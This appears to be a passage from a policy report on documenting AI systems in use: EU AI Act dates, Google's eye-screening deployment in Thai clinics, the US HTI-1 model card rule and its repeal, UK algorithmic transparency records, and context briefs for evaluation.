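| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

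Two smaller provisions on the setting of use are already in force. Deployers must take steps to improve their staff's understanding of AI, taking into account the context of use and the people affected, though the Omnibus weakened this duty. The Omnibus also allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A university could therefore check, under strict conditions, whether the software flags students from some ethnic groups more often, but it is not required to.

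Even after December 2027, many systems will remain exempt. The rules will cover a type of system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling copies of the unchanged design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a private college bought an old exam product in 2029 and used it on students unlike any the developer had considered, the exemption would probably continue because the design would be the same.

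The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. Developers who follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has published in its Official Journal for this purpose, can presume they comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on how developers manage quality within their organisation, appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development, so no harmonised standard yet explains how closely data must match the setting of use.

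ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, also has documentation templates for AI. Developers can use them to organise their records, but the templates are not harmonised standards under the Act and do not create a presumption of compliance.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who wants more documentation could make the same point about the delay, which will help only if the missing standards arrive before the new dates.

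### Intended purpose and actual use

It makes sense to base a law on intended purpose because an authority has to decide which rules apply before anyone has used the product, when a stated purpose is all it can examine. Developers also cannot evade the definition simply by writing "for research only" in the manual, because if they advertise the product to schools, they have to answer for the advertisements. Developers of high-risk systems must consider foreseeable misuse, and a deployer who gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties. In 2026 lawmakers reaffirmed the principle for safety functions, which now depend on the purpose the developer has determined.

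A developer can describe a system's intended purpose perfectly and still tell people nothing about how it will be used on them. One of Hupont and colleagues' cards describes a smart camera that takes a picture when everyone in front of it is smiling, and its stated purpose is harmless. But an office in Beijing installed a similar system that let employees open the front door or print documents only if they smiled. The management said it wanted a positive atmosphere, while some employees felt that the system was manipulating their emotions. The Act now bans emotion recognition in workplaces, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains, but a camera that only checks for a smile may fall outside the ban.

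Defenders can fairly reply that the employer should take responsibility because it changed the purpose, but the employer may be unable to write the documents. If the original developer has clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system, the Act does not require the developer to hand over its documentation. The employer would then have to give the authorities datasheets about data it has never seen.

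The way a system is used often changes while its purpose stays the same. For example, an overworked instructor may start to accept every alert without watching the recording, or a university may extend remote exams to students who live with their families. The purpose is still to detect cheating, and the developer's documents remain correct. These changes can cause emergent bias, and the Omnibus acknowledges that harmful bias can result from deployers' actions.

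Some of the Act's rules already go beyond a system's intended purpose. Its new ban on sexual deepfakes covers systems not built to make them, if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Developers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Developers of high-risk systems will have to monitor how they perform after sale. The Omnibus dropped the planned compulsory template for monitoring plans, and the Commission will instead publish a voluntary one by September 2027.

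Intended purpose therefore seems adequate for deciding which rules apply to a product and who should be held responsible, but it can't replace a description of how the system is used. The impact assessment could supply that description, but even there deployers describe how they will use the system "in line with its intended purpose", and many deployers don't have to write one. A private company that screens job applicants with AI will have to follow the instructions and monitor the system, but unless it provides a public service, Article 27 does not require it to record who its applicants are or how its recruiters use the scores.

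## Clinical tools: eye screening in Thailand and the US disclosure rule

The EU's rules for high-risk AI don't apply yet, so nobody knows how much the documents they require will help, but medicine has some relevant experience. In Thailand, researchers watched nurses use Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease and saw problems that mostly wouldn't have appeared in a description of its training data. In the United States, companies that make electronic health records have had to document their predictive tools since January 2025. The government has decided to drop that requirement at the end of 2026, partly because it found no sign that anyone was using the documents.

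### Google's eye screening in eleven Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if not treated in time. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 1,500 eye doctors, about 200 of whom specialise in the retina. Nurses in local clinics therefore photograph patients' retinas and send the pictures to a specialist, who may take up to ten weeks to reply. Google's software could assess a picture within minutes, while the patient was still at the clinic.

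Google's software had already done well in tests. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Retinal Fundus Photographs*, trained an early version on about 128,000 photographs from the United States and India. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity in a nationwide screening program*, tested a later version on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's own screening programme. The software detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for human graders. This was good evidence that the software worked on Thai patients' eyes, although all the photographs in the Thai test were "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess.

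Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then studied how the software was used, in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Between November 2018 and August 2019 they visited eleven clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the staff. The visits accompanied a separate trial of the software's accuracy.

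In the first six months, the clinics put 1,838 photographs through the system, and it rejected 393 (21%) as ungradable. To avoid mistakes, the software was designed to reject a picture with a slight blur or a dark area, even if the rest of the picture showed clear signs of disease. Nurses found this frustrating because they could often read the rejected pictures themselves.

Lighting was one reason for the poor pictures. A good photograph of the retina needs a wide pupil, and pupils widen in the dark. Only two of the eleven clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken.

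Poor internet connections also delayed screening. The software ran on remote computers, so nurses had to upload each picture, which took 60 to 90 seconds in some clinics. The queue grew while they waited. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and the staff screened 100 patients that day instead of the 200 they had expected.

Nurses also had little time to retake pictures, since they did the screening alongside their other work with diabetic patients. Each attempt flashed another bright light in the patient's eye, and one nurse said she would try only twice because patients couldn't take more.

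Under the trial's original rules, any patient whose picture was rejected as ungradable had to see an eye specialist, usually at a hospital some distance away. Patients could lose a day's work and pay for the journey only to learn that their eyes were healthy. Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the trial for this reason. One nurse estimated that 40% to 50% of patients declined because they thought they would have to go to the hospital.

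Most of the researchers worked for Google, which makes these unflattering findings more credible. But they relied mainly on observation and interviews, so they can't tell how many of the 393 rejections darker rooms would have prevented. The share of patients affected could be higher than 21%, because one bad picture prevents a complete result, or lower, because nurses sometimes succeeded at the second attempt.

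### Which causes the training data could have revealed

The table shows how much a complete datasheet for Google's training and test photographs would have helped a Thai health official who read it before the clinics started using the system.

| Problem in the clinics | What the datasheet could have revealed | What only the clinic could record |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected pictures | That earlier tests left out poor pictures; the cameras and lighting behind the good ones | Whether staff can darken the room |
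| Slow results | Nothing | Upload times and breakdowns |
| Repeated attempts | At most, how many attempts a usable picture took | Patients per nurse; how many flashes patients will put up with |
| Unwanted referrals | Nothing | Distance to the hospital; the cost of a day off work |

The datasheet would have been most useful for anticipating rejected pictures. In one of the two test collections that Gulshan and colleagues used, about 12% of the 9,963 photographs were not fully gradable. An official who knew this could have expected the software to reject many pictures in Thailand, and asked what would happen to the patients whose pictures were rejected. The comparison is rough, because people judged the quality of the test pictures while the software judged the Thai ones.

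Even so, the datasheet would have left out how strict the software was about picture quality. That strictness belongs on a model card because it was a design choice: Google could have set a lower standard and accepted more wrong answers. A card could have stated the standard and the need for a darkened room and a reliable connection, but Google would still not have known how many clinics met those conditions.

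The referral problem is the clearest example of something no developer's document would contain. The distance to the nearest eye specialist determined whether a rejected picture meant a small nuisance or a lost day's wages, but it isn't a fact about the software. The nurses knew about the problem from the start, but it was written down only because researchers asked them. This suggests that people who have this knowledge may not record it unless someone gives them a reason to.

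The patients in the 2019 test and those in the clinics came from the same country and had the same disease, and comparing their ages and ethnicities would probably have raised no concerns. The mismatch was in the rooms, the internet connection and the journey to the hospital.

### Later deployments

After these findings, the researchers changed the trial's rules, which required no change to the model. Eye specialists looked at rejected pictures together with the patient's medical records, so an ungradable picture no longer led automatically to a hospital visit.

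*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the trial, which covered 7,651 patients at nine clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The software detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who reviewed the same pictures. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the patients without it. The software was therefore at least as accurate as the specialists, and the problems Beede and colleagues saw were not signs of a bad model.

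However, the programme referred 31.5% of the patients because of signs of serious disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable picture. With so many referrals, it depends heavily on whether patients can reach a hospital and whether the hospital has room for them. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues concluded that anyone introducing such software on a large scale must consider local conditions and workflows.

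The largest published deployment is a programme in India that has screened more than 600,000 people. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares the software's answers with specialists' judgements for a sample of about 4,500 patients from 45 sites in Tamil Nadu. The software detected about 97% of the most serious cases and correctly cleared about 96% of the other patients. This kind of monitoring is valuable, and few developers publish it. But accuracy figures don't measure how many patients left because the queue was slow or never went to the hospital after a referral.

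In October 2024, Google announced that it had licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand, which aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years. The software is therefore now being introduced in clinics by companies that did not develop it. They will need to know what Google's researchers learned about dark rooms and slow connections, but none of the standard documents has a fixed place for this information.

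### The 31 source attributes

The US rule came closer than most to providing such a place. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary for the makers, but hospitals need a certified system to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had one in 2021. ONC's HTI-1 rule, completed at the end of 2023, required certified systems to show users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that the maker supplies. Typical tools are sepsis alerts and scores for a patient's risk of returning to hospital soon.

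ONC later called these attributes "model cards", after the earlier machine learning proposal. They also draw partly on the one-page "Model Facts" label that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) had designed, first for its own sepsis model. DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* notes that the rule cited the label several times, and offers an updated version that anyone may adapt.

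The attributes fall into nine groups. The last column of the table shows what each group could have included about the Thai clinics if the rule had applied to Google's software there.

| Group (number of attributes) | What the developer supplies | What it could have recorded in Thailand |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output (4) | Developer, funder, meaning and type of the output | None of the problems |
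| Purpose (4) | Intended use, patients and users; role in the decision | That nurses would use the software during a visit |
| Cautioned uses (2) | Tasks, settings and patients to avoid; known risks and limits | A warning about bright rooms and slow connections |
| Development data (4) | Reasons for including or excluding data; demographic variables and representation; relevance to the intended setting | The exclusion of poor pictures; differences in lighting |
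| Fairness (2) | Steps to make the output fair and to reduce bias | None of the problems |
| External validation (4) | Where, how, on whom and by whom others tested the tool | That the earlier Thai test used only clear pictures |
| Performance (5) | Accuracy and fairness on the original and on other data; studies of effects on patients | The share of rejected pictures, if the developer counted it |
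| Maintenance and local validation (4) | How the developer monitors accuracy and fairness; results on local data | The 21% rejection rate, once the clinics had started |
| Updates (2) | How often the developer updates and corrects the tool | None of the problems |

Several attributes on the list could therefore have covered the poor pictures. The most promising is the relevance of the training data to the intended setting, a comparison that the EU's AI Act will also require. Google could have written there that its photographs came from places where staff could control the light. But it would have needed to know that lighting mattered, and it seems to have learned this by visiting the clinics.

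Upload times could have come under known limits, but the rule had no attribute for the number of patients per nurse, the distance to a hospital or what happens to people whom the software can't assess. "Role in the decision" only describes whether a tool is meant to inform, support or replace a clinician's decision, so it doesn't cover workflow.

Local validation is the part of the rule most relevant to who should document the setting of use, because the results can only come from a hospital's own patients. Certified systems also had to let authorised users at the hospital change the attributes and add to them, so the deployer could edit the developer's documentation. A clinic with bright rooms could have used this to record its rejection rate where the next user would see it.

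However, the rule did not require results on local data or from external validation. If either was unavailable, the system only had to indicate this, so a card could comply without the information that a hospital would find most useful.

Local results can differ greatly from a developer's own. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a sepsis alert made by Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital record systems, on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the threshold tested, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Hundreds of hospitals were using it at the time. The attributes on validation were supposed to bring results like these to a hospital's attention before it switched on a tool.

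HTI-1 also covered only tools supplied by the makers of certified record systems. A start-up that sold a sepsis alert directly to hospitals didn't have to provide the attributes, and Google wouldn't have had to either if it had sold its eye-screening software separately.

### HTI-5 and the end of the requirement

In December 2025, a year after the attributes became compulsory, ONC proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would abolish them. ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. One of the revisions would "fully remove" the model card requirements.

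ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reports in *Department of Health and Human Services* that the rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October and takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few provisions that start on 1 January. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the rule removes all 31 source attributes on 28 December, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both requirements formally remain in force until then.

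ONC's final rule removes 14 criteria instead of the 34 originally planned, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as significantly scaled back. The rule still removes the model cards, although most people who commented on that change opposed it. Hospitals may still ask for the same information, and developers may still choose to supply it.

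### The government's reasons

In the proposal, ONC argued mainly that people didn't use the attributes. Developers had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to study them while treating patients. ONC knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It also knew of no hospital that had dropped a poor algorithm, or tested one on its own patients, because of the attributes. It concluded that it had been wrong to expect hospitals to find the information valuable when choosing tools.

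This unusually frank admission deserves weight because ONC had estimated in HTI-1 that hospitals with better information would choose more accurate tools, and that for sepsis this could save up to $3 billion over ten years. By the end of 2025, it had found no research showing that the attributes had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI.

ONC also thought the rule was uneven. Makers of certified record systems had to document and manage the risks of their tools, while other technology companies selling similar tools to the same hospitals did not. The makers called this "simply unacceptable", and ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal power to treat everyone alike. The complaint is fair, but if Congress had given ONC that power, extending the requirement to the other companies would have solved the problem just as well as abolishing it.

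The remaining reasons concern cost and politics. Developers told ONC that the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation. A January 2025 presidential order also called for a review of rules that followed from the previous administration's AI policy. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, predicts that lighter requirements will bring new companies into the market and give hospitals more choice. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports expected savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and doesn't show how much developers spent on describing their tools.

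Nonalgorithmic adds that, according to the final rule, one reason is that ONC now considers algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record systems, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, but did not mention model cards specifically.

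### The objectors' reasons

The objectors' best answer is that ONC was looking at the wrong readers. Nonalgorithmic agrees that few clinicians open a model card during treatment but argues that they were never its main readers, a point some of the public comments also made. The people who need the information are those who decide whether a hospital should buy a tool and those who later check whether it works as the developer promised. They might read a card once before the purchase and again when something goes wrong, so a card could be useful even if it is rarely opened.

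The California Attorney General (2026) objected in a letter to ONC that February, comparing the attributes to a nutrition label. The comparison only partly supports the objectors. Although most shoppers ignore most labels, a label can still be worth having if the manufacturer improves the product because a few careful readers check it, or might. But nobody has shown that Epic or its competitors improved a tool because they had to describe it.

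Before the final rule came out, The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argued that the proposal would weaken oversight by scaling back the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. Nonalgorithmic points out that the FDA doesn't review many of the tools built into these records, so only the rule against discrimination will still apply to them.

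That rule makes the removal harder to defend. Since May 2025, hospitals that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. One of the 31 attributes was a list of which of these factors a tool uses as inputs. Hospitals will still have to find this out once developers, who know the answer, are no longer required to provide it.

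### Whether anyone reads them

Neither side has good figures on how often people opened the attributes. ONC reports in the final rule that clinicians rarely did so during care. This is probably true, but ONC's evidence in the proposal was the absence of public data, which is weak evidence when nobody had to publish any. Record systems could probably have counted how often users opened a card, and ONC could have asked for those counts before deciding. The attributes had also been available for less than a year when ONC published the proposal, so a hospital that buys a tool every few years may not have needed them yet.

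The objectors argue that hospital committees are the real readers, but they also haven't shown how many committees read the cards or how many rejected a tool after reading them.

In one set of interviews, clinicians talked through cases that included an early warning score, an estimate of whether a patient is about to get worse. They based their first assessments on the patient's clinical data and didn't mention the score. When the interviewers asked about it, the clinicians were unsure how to interpret it and wanted to know how its makers had derived and validated it. This supports ONC's view that clinicians won't look for a document in the middle of their work, and suggests that they would like someone to have checked the facts in that document.

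INFLUENCE, a prediction tool for breast cancer, estimates the risk that the disease will return in patients who have completed treatment. When researchers applied it to decisions about the first treatment, it led to poor recommendations. Two ordinary source attributes, the intended use and the intended patients, would have warned against this. Such a warning has to be short and plain to work, because developers' reports are often too technical for clinicians to understand.

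Before HTI-1, the documentation for 12 widely used Epic models contained a median of 39% of the relevant items in 15 sets of reporting guidelines. Information on fairness and reliability was often missing. If the cards required under HTI-1 were similarly incomplete, readers who tried one may have had little reason to open another. Nobody seems to have repeated the count for these cards, so it isn't clear whether the rule led developers to disclose more.

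Hospitals' own testing gives a better idea of who might use the attributes. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023, before the requirement began. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the maker of their record system. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Many hospitals therefore have staff who could use a developer's figures. Hospitals that don't test their tools have to rely on what the developer tells them, and the document won't protect their patients if nobody there reads it.

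On this evidence, ONC had a good case for no longer requiring record systems to display 31 attributes to every clinician, but a much weaker one for letting developers withhold the same facts from buyers. It could have required developers to give buyers a file of these facts at the time of sale and after each major update. This would have reached the right readers and might have cost less, because developers would not have had to build the display into their software.

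Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts instead. A large university hospital can probably do that, but a small rural one, which may have only one realistic supplier and no data scientist, has little power to insist. It is also less able to check whether a tool works on its patients.

Hospitals will also be responsible for monitoring, and Nonalgorithmic gives an example of what a record of use can reveal. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, according to records that a civil liberties group obtained through a lawsuit, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the software had not. This doesn't prove that the software was bad, since it may be designed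 to refer every doubtful case to a clinician. But patients' access to treatment clearly depended on the reviewers as much as on the model, and only a record of what people did with its output could show this.

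## Records written by the deploying organisation: public registers and context briefs

Organisations that use AI, usually public bodies, publish entries in public registers that explain each system's purpose and how staff act on its results. The registers are meant to make some of this information available without a lawsuit. In Texas, for example, a civil liberties group had to go to court to learn what clinicians did with the output of Medicare's approval software. A context brief covers similar subjects, but an organisation writes it mainly for itself, to decide how to test a system and whether to adopt it. Because the deployer writes both documents, they can include facts about staff and routines that a developer could only guess at.

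### The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The UK government introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. It consists of a template and a public website with the completed records. Use was voluntary until February 2024, when the government made it compulsory for central government. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies this duty to all departments, and to arm's-length bodies (public agencies with some independence from ministers) that serve the public or routinely deal with it. Local councils in England are exempt, though some publish records anyway.

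Under the policy, a tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it deals with the public directly. This depends more on the use than on the software. For example, a program that turns handwriting into text needs a record when a department runs it on application forms, because it might misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances, but not when an archive runs it on old documents. Few of the developers' documents distinguish between uses of the same software in this way. The policy doesn't cover informal uses, such as civil servants summarising internal meetings with Microsoft Copilot, or tools that haven't reached the pilot stage.

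Each record has a short summary for the public and a longer part for readers such as journalists, researchers and other public bodies. One real record covers a tool that helps inspectors decide which vehicle-testing garages to visit, and another covers a tool that Camden Council uses to find tenants who are falling behind on rent. The guidance for public bodies, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), explains the fields with a fictional record for "Y Council", which uses software to assign children to secondary schools.

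| Part of the record | What the deployer writes | Entry for Y Council |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | What the tool does and why | Assigns school places by the published admissions criteria |
| Owner and responsibility | Team, accountable official, suppliers | Head of the education division; a company called AI Tools UK built the tool |
| Description and rationale | Scope, benefits, previous process, alternatives | Replaces a set of spreadsheets; saves five employees four weeks' work each |
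| Decision-making process | How staff use the output, scale, training, appeals | About 3,000 places a year; staff check them and can override the tool; parents have two weeks to appeal |
| Technical specification and data | Models, performance, data, sensitive attributes | Two models; the data on applicants include sex, religion and disability |

The last part covers risks and impact assessments. The government estimates that writing a record takes three to five hours once the team has the information, slightly longer than Bender and Friedman's estimate for a data statement.

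### What the school record reveals

The sample record includes useful information about the setting. The old spreadsheets relied heavily on one employee's knowledge, and the council feared that the process would fail if that person left. AI Tools UK might never have mentioned this, but it affects how a reader judges the software, since the alternative was also risky. According to the record, the admissions team looks over the results, schools can review their own allocations, and a director approves the list.

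It's less clear how much these checks achieve, because the record doesn't include the council's counts of staff overrides and successful appeals. If staff changed three places out of 3,000, the tool might be very accurate, or the team might be approving a long list without looking closely, so a reader would also need to know how much time the team has to check it.

The record is much weaker on training data. One of the two models applies the council's admissions rules. The other, Z-NET, is a proprietary neural network that estimates how long each child's journey to school would take, which the rules then use. The record describes Z-NET's training data only as "a range of transport and telecommunications data". If these are phone locations, for example, they may describe adults' journeys better than those of 11-year-olds without phones. Under the guidance, each model should have its own model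 and data sections, but in the example these are filled in only for the admissions rules.

This omission could make it harder for parents to appeal. The council expects an appeal to succeed only if it shows that the criteria were applied incorrectly, and parents who think a travel time is wrong would have to challenge the estimate without knowing what it was based on.

The record has a full entry for the data on applicants, but one of its claims is too strong. The council describes the data as representative "by definition" because they include every applicant. That is true of the data used each year when the tool runs, but the data used to develop it came from children who had enrolled the year before, so families who applied and then chose a private school may be missing. The council also checks whether children's chances of getting a preferred school are independent of their sex and religion,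 and adjusts the model if the score falls below 0.85. The record has no such threshold for disability, even though the data include it.

A newer template might have prevented the first of these mistakes. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) announced a version that separates the data used to develop a model from the data it processes in operation. This also makes the template easier to use for bought-in tools and large language models, where the deployer often has only the operational data. A council could now describe its applicants fully and say that it doesn't know where the travel-time data came from, which would make the record more honest but wouldn't help a parent with an appeal.

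### How many records exist

The register grew slowly at first. In March 2024 it contained seven records, and only eight of 32 public bodies told the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, that they always or usually complied with the standard, as Computer Weekly reported. In its *ATRS joint letter* (2024), Public Law Project complained that the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions, which run immigration and benefits, used algorithmic tools but had never submitted a record. It attributed this to the standard's lack of a legal basis.

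Making records compulsory led to more being published. Later in 2024, a UK government press release listed 14 new ones, including one for a Home Office tool that, judging by its name, routes visit applications by complexity. There were 59 records by May 2025 and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website.

It is harder to tell how many records there should be. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year. It gives no total for those tools, so outsiders can't check the claim. The target also left out arm's-length bodies and any tool that a department started using after March 2025. Most importantly, departments drew up the lists themselves, so a department that overlooked half of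 its tools could still have met the target.

Departments can overlook algorithmic tools for practical reasons. Large departments have many teams, and Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* describes how officials had to search each organisation for tools before anyone could write about them. The penalties are also mild. When departments seek approval for some of their riskier digital spending, they must explain how they are meeting the commitment to publish, but the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) states that answering "no" will not lead to automatic rejection.

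The United States had a larger count even before its inventory became compulsory. A 2020 census found 157 uses of AI across 64 of 142 agencies. The Advancing American AI Act and an executive order later required agencies to list their uses. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) compared the inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025 and found that each one changed what agencies had to answer. These changes make it hard to follow a system over time, because its entry may change when only the form has changed. The information an agency reported also depended on how it classified each use, which may tempt agencies to choose a classification with fewer questions. The UK avoids that temptation by using one template for all tools, but departments still decide whether a tool needs a record.

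The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that only 18% of countries require governments to disclose their own AI systems, the lowest result for any of its indicators. A requirement doesn't guarantee useful documents. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but a year later researchers found that many were hard to locate or not very informative (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

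It is also uncertain who uses the British records. In research for the standard, members of the public welcomed the idea of a register but expected specialists, rather than themselves, to read it and scrutinise the tools. This division of labour is reasonable and resembles the one that defenders of the US model cards proposed for hospital committees. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service examined how well the records improve public understanding and trust, but its summary of progress doesn't give the results. Trust would be a poor measure of success, because a good record should lower people's trust in a tool that works badly.

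### The context brief

A public record usually appears when a tool is already in use or on trial. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, want organisations to study the setting before they choose how to evaluate a system. They worry that standard tests measure a model's abilities without showing whether it will save work in a particular office or merely move the work to someone else. Their process, context specification, has four main steps:

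1. The organisation gathers its inputs, including the system's purpose, the people involved, the limits on time and money, existing documents and logs, and any rules that apply.
2. It elicits concerns through interviews, workshops or surveys with people who make decisions about the system, use it, or may gain or lose from it.
3. It groups these concerns and turns them into constructs. A construct is a defined concept, such as over-reliance, that people can't observe directly but can measure through its signs.
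4. It matches each construct to possible indicators, meaning things that somebody can observe or count.

Language models can help with the second step by summarising policies, job advertisements and earlier decisions. But Holmes and colleagues think finding out about time pressure, incentives and informal workarounds usually requires talking to people. This seems right, because staff rarely write down that they skip a check when they are busy.

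The results go into a context brief. It lists the people involved, the points at which they make decisions, what is still uncertain and what evidence would settle it. It also describes "linking mechanisms", which are plausible ways a system's output could lead to a real outcome. In hiring, for instance, a ranking may influence recruiters both through its scores and because they read the applications at the top first.

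### From a manager's worry to a measurement

The worked example is a publicly owned rail company with 1,000 employees in 20 regions. It needs controllers for its rail operations, a job where mistakes can endanger people, and it receives many applications. It plans to buy software that ranks the applicants and includes a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about them.

Holmes and colleagues match four worries to constructs, but they don't give a measurement for each one. The last column of the table gives examples of what the company could measure.

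| Worry | Construct | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool creating rework for my staff, or saving time? | Productivity | Staff time per application, including repeated checks |
| Are employees relying on it too much and losing skills? | Over-reliance | How often recruiters change their own judgement after seeing the ranking |
| Is it shifting liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Who has to answer when a candidate complains |
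| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates for different groups, before and after |

Suppose a recruiter needs ten minutes to assess an application by hand and four minutes with the tool, but distrusts some of the rankings and reassesses those applications by hand. If this happens with 30% of applications, the average is 4 + 0.3 × 10, or seven minutes, so the tool saves time. At 70%, the average is 11 minutes and the tool wastes time. The break-even point is 60%. A vendor could supply the four-minute figure, but only the rail company can find out how often its recruiters reassess applications by hand.

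Even this measurement could miss some of the rework. If the software favours applicants who later struggle when trains are delayed, the extra work falls on the managers who have to train or replace them. The manager asked about "my staff", and the answer depends on whose staff they are. A broad term such as productivity can obscure this difference unless the brief defines it carefully.

The sample brief is most useful on over-reliance. It describes an emerging habit of trusting the top-ranked candidates by default when short of time, and lists what the company doesn't yet know: how often recruiters override the ranking, in which direction, whether anyone records this, and whether they read the chatbot's summary before the application itself. By itself, a low override rate could mean that the ranking is good or that nobody questions it. The company could learn more by having recruiters judge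 a sample of applications before they see the ranking. Holmes and colleagues emphasise that some questions can be answered by testing the software on a computer, but over-reliance caused by a busy workplace has to be studied in that workplace.

The brief is less convincing on fairness. Applicants appear in the preparatory list of people affected, but the sample brief names only recruiters, a hiring manager and a representative of operations, and the interviews are with HR staff, managers and senior leaders. None of the evidence listed would show whether the tool treats older applicants or ethnic minorities worse. The published brief is only a short sample, but it shows how easily a description of the setting can end up covering mainly the employer's concerns.

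Holmes and colleagues illustrate a method with a hypothetical rail company, which they acknowledge can't stand in for observations of a real one. They leave trials in real organisations to future work, some of it through a research programme at Virginia State University. A useful trial would check whether a company that wrote a brief made a different decision from a similar company that only read the vendor's documents. It should also examine the difficulties that Holmes and colleagues expect: many organisations lack people with the skills to run the process, their internal documents are often out of date, and office politics can limit what employees will put on record.

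*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file, called a policy card, that sets rules for a deployment instead of describing it. The card is meant for AI systems that act on their own, and it states which actions a system may take, which it may not, and which need a person's approval. The rail company could use one to stop the software from rejecting anyone without a recruiter's approval, but the card wouldn't show whether the recruiter had read the application.

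### What deployers know and what they lack

Deployers can find out things that no developer can record in advance, such as how far patients in Thailand had to travel to an eye specialist. But this knowledge is spread among an organisation's employees. The recruiter knows that colleagues trust the top of the list, while the official who fills in a form may know only that a human makes the final decision. The ATRS guidance partly deals with this by having one person collect information from the staff who use the tool, its technical team and its supplier. The record's accuracy depends largely on whether that person asks how the work is really done or copies the official procedure.

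Deployers know far less about where a purchased model came from. A public body may buy a tool from one company that obtained the model and its data from another. If a supplier is reluctant to share information, the UK government suggests that the public body explain why transparency matters and go through the questions with the supplier. Its later, firmer policy is that public bodies should tell suppliers, when inviting bids, what they will have to disclose. That is the best time to ask, because a supplier has more reason to answer before it has won the contract. Asking then won't help much if the tool is built on a general-purpose model whose developer describes its training data only in broad categories, since the supplier may not know more than that.

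The standard also requires less detail about data. It focuses mainly on the use case, and the UK government allows flexibility on technical details. When a fact is sensitive, a department can describe its data in general terms or mark a field as exempt. Both of the policy's sample exemptions concern datasets. A register can therefore be a good source on how an office uses a tool but omit whose data the tool was trained on.

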